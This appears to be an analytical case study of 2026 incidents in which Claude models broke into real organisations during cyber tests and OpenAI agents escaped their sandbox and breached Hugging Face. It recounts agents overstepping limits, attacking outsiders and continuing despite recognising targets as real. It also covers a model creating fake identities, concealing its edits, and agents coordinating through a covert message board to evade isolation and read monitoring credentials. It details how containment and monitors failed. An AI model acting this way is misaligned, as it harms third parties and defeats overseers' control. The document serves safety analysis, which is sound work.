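Thorough testing before release would probably have prevented most of Grok's offensive posts, but testing an agent that can attack computers can itself do harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests it had believed were isolated from the internet. Anthropic had started investigating a week earlier, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

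The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a common format in security training. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a private network to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside testing partners, built the environments. Anthropic told each model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

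Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that had led to break-ins, the earliest in April. It stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the first day of the review, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the activity.

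### How the three models responded

| Model | Runs | Sign that the target was real | Response | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | A live website with real users | Recognised a real company and carried on | Copied user data and credentials; deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Genuine internet services | Considered that they might be real, then decided they were simulated | 15 outside systems ran its malicious package; it entered one company's database |
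| Internal research model | 1 | A real company's name | Stopped | Broke into one company's system |

In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without finding the flag. It then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its chain of thought that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. According to the July account, these runs reached a database with several hundred rows of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added that in one run the model had also deleted a user's account.

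Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. Early on, it wrote that this would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the machines was 2026. Over more than 1,300 further actions, it tried to open the accounts it needed, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour of its publication, but by then 15 outside systems had run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's system leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's database.

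The research model lost its target because the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. When it later recognised a real company's name, it declared the system out of scope and stopped.

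The research model was the newest of the three. In July, Anthropic took the model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism, but warned that three uncontrolled incidents could not establish a trend. The warning was justified, because when Anthropic later replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

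### The missing layers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, conceded that the company had largely relied on one safeguard layer, the configuration of the test environment. Its accounts identify several others that were absent:

- Nobody had checked every possible route to the internet before the tests began.
- The prompts did not say which systems the model could attack, or limit where it could look for the flag.
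- No monitor watched the runs as they happened, although each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.
- Neither company had reviewed the transcripts or network logs closely enough to notice the break-ins afterwards.
- Anthropic had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks in its released models.

Switching off the filters was a reasonable choice, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do and the filters would have ended the sessions almost immediately. But it was safe only if the test environment was sealed, which made checking the seal more important. A basic check is easy, since an engineer can try to load a web page from the test machine. A thorough check takes more work because it must also cover indirect routes. The research model, for example, reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack.

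Anthropic has not explained the misunderstanding in detail, but the division of work suggests how it could have arisen. Irregular built the environments, and Anthropic's prompt described them to the model. Most of Anthropic's cyber tests have no internet connection, so its staff could easily have assumed that Irregular, a specialist supplier, had set these up the same way. Some cyber tests do need a connection, so Irregular could have assumed that Anthropic would ask for isolation where it was needed and check that it was in place. The line in the prompt could then have been mistaken for proof that somebody had checked.

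That line also made the open connection a common-cause failure. The connection removed the isolation and made the prompt false, and the false prompt gave the models a reason to dismiss signs that their targets were real. The same fault therefore weakened the last remaining safeguard, the models' own judgment.

The supplier is another possible common cause, because Irregular had built every environment in which Anthropic found a break-in. If a supplier reuses a faulty configuration, every laboratory testing in those environments is exposed to the fault. Anthropic urged other developers to search their own records. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) mentions a similar incident involving Meta's model Muse Spark. A shared supplier could explain similar failures at several laboratories, but so could a shared habit of treating tests as harmless.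 METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### Dividing responsibility between a laboratory and its supplier

Irregular was best placed to isolate the test environment, and it had chosen the name of the fictional company that Opus 4.7 confused with a real one. Anthropic could have verified the isolation, set limits in the prompt and monitored the runs. It also knew more than any supplier could about how capable its unreleased models were, and it had decided to run them without filters.

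In July, Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible rule for a customer with several suppliers, because correcting one supplier's configuration does not fix the others. Anthropic had also had a recent chance to find the gap. In the spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but it later acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

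In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to disconnecting the test environment from the internet by default and verifying this before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable and run a live monitor that ends any run that goes out of scope. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no access, because an instruction still applies if a misconfigured machine makes the claim false.

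These practices make someone responsible for each check, which the earlier arrangement apparently did not do. But Anthropic still depends on its partners to follow the practices, so it needs to test the isolation itself or ask them for evidence that they have tested it.

### The incident that the first search missed

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. The incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in another of Irregular's exercises and went unnoticed for about seven months.

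The model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised this and tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it found an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information. Irregular's open connection made the break-in possible, but a working abort command would probably have ended the run long before it happened.

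Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity. This is much better evidence than the July review, which covered only runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, because a wrong belief about internet access had caused the incidents.

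The omission strengthened criticism from Congress. In a letter of 2 September, Representative Greg Casar (2026) called Anthropic's reply to his earlier questions insufficient. The reply had not fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones, and Anthropic disclosed the fourth a week later. Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July, and he argued that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. The timing of Anthropic's review, which began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, supports his argument.

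Casar also complained that Anthropic was withholding the logs that would let outsiders test its claims. In July the company had promised to release a redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run within a week, but it released the transcript with its September assessment. Outsiders can now check the company's interpretation of one of the four incidents.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that Claude had believed, arguably with reason, that everything it could reach was part of a simulation. On 31 August the company kept the operational explanation but added two alignment failures: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

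The September assessment withdrew the July judgment. Anthropic conceded that it had based strong claims about Claude's beliefs only on what Claude said about them. It had since replayed parts of the runs, edited the evidence shown to the models and questioned them at different points.

Mythos 5 performed worst. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, only 1 per cent of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly recognised this. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but seldom did so once committed to a plan.

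Anthropic next replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 settled on the PyPI attack. When Anthropic added evidence that the registry was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the registry might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still went ahead with the attack in about 45 per cent of replays, with or without this evidence. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package there, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22 per cent of replays.

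A reminder of the rules worked best when it came immediately before an action. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

The other two models responded better to changes in the test. Opus 4.7 had assumed that it had permission to attack the real company. When Anthropic added a notice prohibiting access, Opus 4.7 touched the company's system in 23 per cent of replays, down from about 69 per cent. A stronger note from the operator reduced this to zero. When told in its instructions that it could end an impossible task without penalty, the research model gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay.

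These results change the ranking suggested by the July account, in which Opus 4.7 seemed the most troubling model because it knowingly continued attacking a real company. Opus 4.7 would usually leave the company alone when told that it lacked permission, whereas Mythos 5 could write that a target might be real and still attack it just as often. The results also show why neither diagnosis is enough alone. Clear limits and a way to give up would have prevented much of the damage, but a well-behaved model would have stopped without them.

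The same reasoning could also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested one of its existing transcript-review systems on the Mythos 5 run, the system flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's written claims about a simulation led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the system flagged about 50 per cent.

The experiments are limited because Anthropic was investigating its own products, relied heavily on language models to classify the results, and could not perfectly recreate the original conditions. Tools for inspecting the models' internal states gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it never wrote down, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive. The comparisons between edited and unedited replays are stronger evidence, because classification errors would tend to affect both.

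### A test with the internet deliberately on

If a false statement about the internet was the main cause, models that were meant to have access should behave better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had inadvertently tested this in July. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the models internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, the models also took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

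| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it.

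Mythos 5 therefore acted against outsiders in 21 per cent of its runs, although nobody had told it that it had no internet access. This result and the much lower rate for other models in the same test count strongly against the July diagnosis. Some of the behaviour was also worse than in the four incidents that Anthropic had found, where Claude never hid what it had done or tried to work with other agents. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and reused. This contact meant that the runs were not fully independent, so 21 per cent may overstate how often Mythos 5 would act this way alone.

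AISI's test had operational faults, so it does not show that the model was the only cause. A misconfigured prompt sometimes led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, and according to Out-Law, AISI had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. But some runs went wrong even when the model had the correct instructions, so the misconfigured prompt cannot be the whole explanation. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison, it was also unclear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

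AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. This is the pattern Leveson describes, in which a design stays in use after the assumption that made it safe no longer holds. There was also a recent warning, because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken out of a closed environment, and the unsanctioned activity in AISI's test began on 25 July. But AISI's test had an open connection, so the lesson was less obvious then than it looks now.

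On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published further studies of the episode. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed the nine runs and said that open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Kumari reports that in replays from one point in the run, Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack 83 per cent of the time, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

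Warnings worked much better before the attack began than during it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 83 to 13 per cent when researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that real people could be harmed. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2 per cent of replays, and in only 5 per cent when the researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. This matches the fading effect of reminders in the PyPI case. It also suggests that a monitor should end a run that goes out of scope rather than just warn the model.

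Newer models appear to do better, but still perform poorly. In simulated exercises that Anthropic based on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. If awareness is the reason, the improvement may disappear outside tests. Simulations cannot easily settle the question, because a model that says it is in a simulation is correct.

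### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic examined Mythos 5's training but found no single root cause of its behaviour. One possible cause was the quality of its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. By spring 2026 the company was producing these faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities for reward hacking. It reinstated them only after they were repaired. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

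To test the effects of such flaws, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. No released model that Anthropic tested misbehaved as badly. The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce reckless agents, but not that they made Mythos 5 reckless, because Anthropic found that mild forms of biased reasoning became less common during that model's training, falling from 3.4 to 2.0 per cent of episodes.

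Another possible cause is a decision Anthropic made shortly before release. It trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included a few environments meant to teach appropriate limits, for example by rewarding the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The second left these environments out, because staff doubted the environments' quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose the second version and now thinks that removing the environments was a mistake.

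The choice resembles OpenAI's decision to release its flattering update because users liked it, but Anthropic had better grounds. As far as Anthropic's account shows, no group of testers had objected, and the measured decline was small. But Anthropic had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed real and simulated signs and had no permitted solution, so its tests could not show what it was giving up.

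A later experiment gives clearer evidence for the remedy than for the cause. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a wider range of these environments. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, it averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But this range was wider than the one Anthropic had removed. The second version had also received penalties for asking unnecessary questions, which may have made it less inclined to stop and check.

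### METR's review

METR could test these conclusions independently. By 9 September it had signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same level of access to internal systems as its own employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

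METR has since published two other works on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a report Anthropic wrote in August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. On 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this study as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. Neither publication establishes how much of the blame for the break-ins belongs to the test environments and how much to the models.

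## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: how containment failed and warnings were missed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during security tests, which prompted Anthropic's review. Unlike Anthropic's models, these agents had no open internet connection, so they made one by attacking a server inside OpenAI. They did this first in May and again in July. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the Hugging Face breach.

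Most of the evidence about those weeks comes from OpenAI. On 26 August, the company published a technical report, which dates the main events to the minute, and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published an independent study the same day. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out all three earlier signs.

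### The assumptions behind the test environment

ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the incident, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with a command line and other tools. OpenAI used the same kind of environment to train its models.

Many tasks require software packages, which programmers normally download from the internet. OpenAI instead used JFrog's Artifactory software to run an internal package server, which fetched packages from the internet and passed them to the agents.

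| Design choice | OpenAI's reason | Assumption about the agents |
|---|---|---|
| A package server instead of an internet connection | Less outside contact and more reliable downloads | They would use the server only to install software |
| One credential shared by many runs | Agents could install the packages they needed | They would not turn ordinary access into control of the server |
| Production safeguards switched off | To measure the models' full ability | They could not get out, whatever they tried |
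| No chain-of-thought monitoring of these tests | Monitoring had concentrated on coding agents | Nobody needed to watch their reasoning inside a sandbox |

OpenAI has published the reasons, but the assumptions are implicit in the design. The package server was a sensible compromise because it exposed the agents to far less of the internet than a direct connection would have. But the server had its own internet connection, so containment depended on the security of the server's software. The usual users of such a server are a company's own programmers, who have little reason to attack it.

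The shared credential is harder to defend. Giving each user separate, limited access is a basic security practice, and sharing a credential makes it harder to tell from the records which agent did what. OpenAI had wanted its controls to prevent that uncertainty.

Switching off the safeguards was reasonable for the same reason as in Anthropic's tests, but it removed a strong layer of protection. When OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

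The server had a second weakness in that agents could store files on it. The same machine that stood between the agents and the internet therefore also let separate test runs leave messages for one another. This created a risk of common-cause failure, because an agent that misused the server could defeat both its isolation from the internet and the isolation between test runs.

OpenAI's engineers knew that agents might try to escape. On 1 July, one of them, Abhishek Bhardwaj, told a conference that a model might try to take over its machine because it was too eager to help. He recommended enclosing each agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The Stack, a technology news site, concluded that OpenAI had secured the sandbox but paid too little attention to the connection leading out of it.

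The technical report partly supports that conclusion. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes, so the isolation was weaker than the talk implied. OpenAI made small virtual machines compulsory throughout this environment only after the incident. But when the second agent then tried to reach the internet directly, the network controls blocked it, and it got out through the package server instead.

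Jason Keirstead, an executive at the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents did not need access to such a server. They could have asked people, or agents outside the sandbox, to put the packages in a folder that the sandboxed agents could read but not change. This would have slowed some work but removed both the route to the internet and the place to leave messages.

### From a stray file to an outage

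According to OpenAI's reconstruction, agents first wrote a file to the package server on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive documents it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the server fetch the documents, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, an agent missing a different file left a note asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

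By 26 May, agents had used information on the board to help find a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server. At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew about the internet access in late May. That is true of one team, but OpenAI has not said which team or whom it told.

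The team could hardly have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face. Letting the training continue may have been reasonable, because models in training often find loopholes, and closing one does not usually require stopping all the work around it. But the team had seen evidence against two of the assumptions that the environment's security depended on, and the people responsible for that security needed to know about it.

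On 26 June, agents used another flaw to turn the shared credential into administrator access to the server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server as a message board and to get into the network. The staff on call nevertheless advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI does not report that they found the administrator access at that time. Responders discovered it on 5 July.

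OpenAI has not explained the advice. One possible reason is that a hacking test naturally produces activity that looks like hacking. If such tests caused 100 alerts a month and only one reflected a real escape, a responder who let every test continue would be right 99 times out of 100 and would grow more confident with each false alarm. Responders would do better to check whether the agent has crossed a boundary set for the test.

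By that rule, the responders had enough information to stop the run. ExploitGym did not require agents in separate runs to exchange messages or move through OpenAI's network. Nobody outside the company depended on the test, so a pause would only have caused a delay. Of all the decisions before the breach, letting the run continue is the hardest to defend, given what the responders had already found.

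### Why the July repair did not hold

The agents used the package server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. OpenAI's responders investigated the next day and found unauthorised accounts and programs, which showed that agents had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had a rebuilt server running and had removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flawed functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. They also told JFrog about the flaw.

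This repair was quick and competent by ordinary standards, and at first it seemed to work. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached a public website.

The agents had found a different function that would fetch pages. By that afternoon they also had a new message board. They no longer had a credential for writing files, but the server let them create folders without logging in, so they wrote messages in the folder names.

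The repair had removed the known flaws but left the arrangement that made such flaws dangerous. Agents with orders to find weaknesses could still reach a complicated server that was connected to the internet and could store their messages. Invented numbers show how little it helps to remove one flaw in this situation. Suppose that the server has ten exploitable flaws, and that each run has one chance in 1,000 of finding any particular flaw. The chance that at least one of 100 runs finds a way out is

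1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Fixing one flaw leaves nine, and the chance of escape by this route falls only to about 59 per cent. With 1,000 runs, it is above 99.9 per cent both before and after the fix. Cutting the agents off from the server would reduce it to zero.

The agents had also changed, because OpenAI had trained its internal research model while the first message board and the route to the internet were available. That model later drove most of the attack. Rebuilding the server erased the messages but not what the model had learned during that training.

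OpenAI took the more general step after the breach by blocking the agents' access to the server and later removing the server from the environment. It could presumably have done the same on 5 July, though this would have stopped work that relied on the server. The flaw the responders fixed was a cause of the June compromise, but the agents' access to such a server better fits the definition of a root cause.

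The responders' approach would have made more sense against a human intruder, who loses access when a company revokes credentials and rebuilds a server. But OpenAI restarted the agents that had broken in and gave them the same kind of hacking task as before. The leaders of the response could have seen this risk without knowing about the message board, because they already knew that agents in a test had taken over a shared server. Resuming on 7 July was therefore premature even given what they knew, although the speed of the next escape would have been hard to predict.

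### The breach and the week before OpenAI recognised its role

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the message board. Early on 11 July, agents obtained confidential information from one of Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The investigators found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which appeared related to cyber tests, but found no access to other customer content.

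Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. None of OpenAI's safeguard layers had revealed that its agents were responsible.

On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure again. They were running on a different unreleased model, and they regained administrator access using login material that earlier agents had left on the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents took control of a machine underneath the package server and read 956 stored secrets. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* pointed out, the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. An intruder might have been able to use them to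 disable the monitoring.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the package server's address and the same outside account in its records. The two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same attack only after comparing these findings. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what its agents had done.

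### Why the leaders of the response did not know about the message board

| Decision | What the people deciding knew | What others at OpenAI knew | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: training continues | An agent was using a message board; agents had reached the internet | Not published | An agent had used a stranger's Hugging Face credential on 13 May |
| 27 June: the test continues | Agents were using the server as a message board and a stepping stone | A team had seen forbidden internet access a month earlier | Agents had gained administrator access the day before |
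| 7 July: tests resume | Agents had taken over the server through a flaw, now fixed | The May team and the June responders had seen the board | Other routes to the internet remained |
| 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | Hugging Face had reported an intrusion | The May team and the June responders had seen warning signs | OpenAI's agents were the intruders |

OpenAI wrote that on 5 July the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident detection and response. Even if news of the May sighting never left a research team, the incident response staff who answered the 27 June alert had identified the board a week before the outage. The information therefore got lost within the response organisation or between its staff and its leaders. OpenAI has not explained how, and was still reviewing its procedures when it published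 its report.

OpenAI promised to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests that these rules had been missing. It also observed that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. A researcher could have seen the message board as a curious form of reward hacking, the responder of 27 June could have seen it as part of a hacking test, and an engineer could have seen the July outage as a server fault. Each view is understandable, but nobody holding just one of them would have known that agents were repeatedly escaping and learning from one another. Leveson's point about decisions that look sound within one department applies here.

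OpenAI's public account also changed. On 5 August, its researchers spoke about the message board at Black Hat, a security conference. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Admits Its Own AI Agents Secretly Built a Hidden Message Board*, they said it had grown for about two months without staff noticing. Three weeks later, OpenAI acknowledged the sightings in May and June. The speakers or the reporter may have simplified the earlier statement, or, two weeks into the investigation, the company may still not have known what its staff had seen.

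OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its shorter account of the same date it wrote that they "should have". The latter is more accurate for 27 June, when the people on call had the relevant facts.

### Earlier warnings to executives

Press reports suggest that some important information did reach people who could act on it, although OpenAI's explanation is that it did not. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper had seen these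 messages. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response to their warning.

An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also said the company recognised that it needed to move faster.

The Financial Times had reported something similar in July. OODA Loop's summary of that article, *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*, cites more than half a dozen people who knew about the matter, some of whom said OpenAI had received a warning that its training methods could lead to a hacking incident, after tests had shown that models could escape their environments. In May, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had also publicly disclosed that an internal model got around its sandbox to post test results on GitHub, a public site for code, although it had been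 told to post them on an internal Slack channel.

Hindsight makes such warnings look more decisive than they were. Employees of a large company raise many concerns, and reporters have no reason to write about those that came to nothing. Perrow's test would require comparing these emails with the others that executives received. But the emails described by the Times correctly identified a specific gap, since OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the tests that led to the breach. It already used such monitors on most of its internal coding agents and on many training runs. Extending them to these tests would have taken computing time and staff, but no new invention.

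The two accounts are compatible, since the executives could have known about the general weakness without knowing about the message board. But they suggest different remedies. Better escalation rules help when information doesn't reach senior people, but they do little if senior people receive a warning and put the release date first.

### What OpenAI changed

Work on containment and monitoring began within days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused some of its training and announced new security procedures. Its main promises on security, monitoring and escalation were these:

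- Restrict or remove outside connections across its research systems, including indirect connections through shared services.
- Run risky code in virtual machines, with two independent sets of network controls.
- Use its own models to attack its test environments regularly, so as to find weaknesses first.
- Monitor the chain of thought in all training and tests in which models use tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so.
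- Aim to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor detects worrying behaviour.
- Expect those who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within a further 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The last rule reverses the burden of proof. The 27 June test continued because the responders saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule it would have stopped unless they could show that nothing was wrong. On 19 July, even if notification and decision had each taken the full 30 minutes, the rule would have stopped the tests by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before agents read the stored secrets.

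But in August the rule still depended on people. OpenAI had written that responders were "expected" to pause the activity, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report described the pause as automatic. OpenAI was still building the tools that would end a test if nobody answered an alert.

OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents had regained internet access more than three days before they first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers, and they often wrote openly about what they were doing. The estimate may still be somewhat optimistic. For its retrospective reviews, OpenAI had tuned its monitors to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, and monitors usually find known problems more easily than new ones.

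Somebody would also have had to act on an extra day of warning for it to help. OpenAI's staff had seen clear signs two weeks before the breach, and other signs more than six weeks before. The new monitoring addresses a lack of alarms, but in May and June the more serious problem was the response to what people had noticed.

### The September bypass and later discoveries

On 20 September, soon after the new measures were introduced, an agent escaped from its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop it. In a later lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company detected the escape within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours, according to IBTimes UK's summary of the complaint. No court has yet tested those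 allegations.

| Layer | OpenAI's promise in August | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Restrict or remove outside connections | The agent reached an outside chatbot |
| Detection | Notify staff within 30 minutes | Monitoring detected the escape within minutes |
| Stopping | Pause within a further 30 minutes unless staff establish a false alarm | The run continued for about two hours |

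If the complaint is right, detection had improved greatly, but containment failed again and the stopping procedure took about twice as long as it should have. The response was still much faster than in July, when almost 12 days passed between the agents' renewed internet access and the first steps to stop the tests. With more than a day's warning, a two-hour delay would probably not have mattered in July. Such a delay matters more when an agent can do damage soon after escaping. At Hugging Face, agents went from running commands on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

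Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades made since the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. According to Frenkel and colleagues, a retrospective review also found other cases of unauthorised internet access that OpenAI had not detected at the time. These cases are stronger evidence of weak monitoring than the September escape, because detecting one escape quickly does not show how many others were missed. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it announced that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. That decision is some evidence that OpenAI was taking warnings more seriously than it had in the spring.

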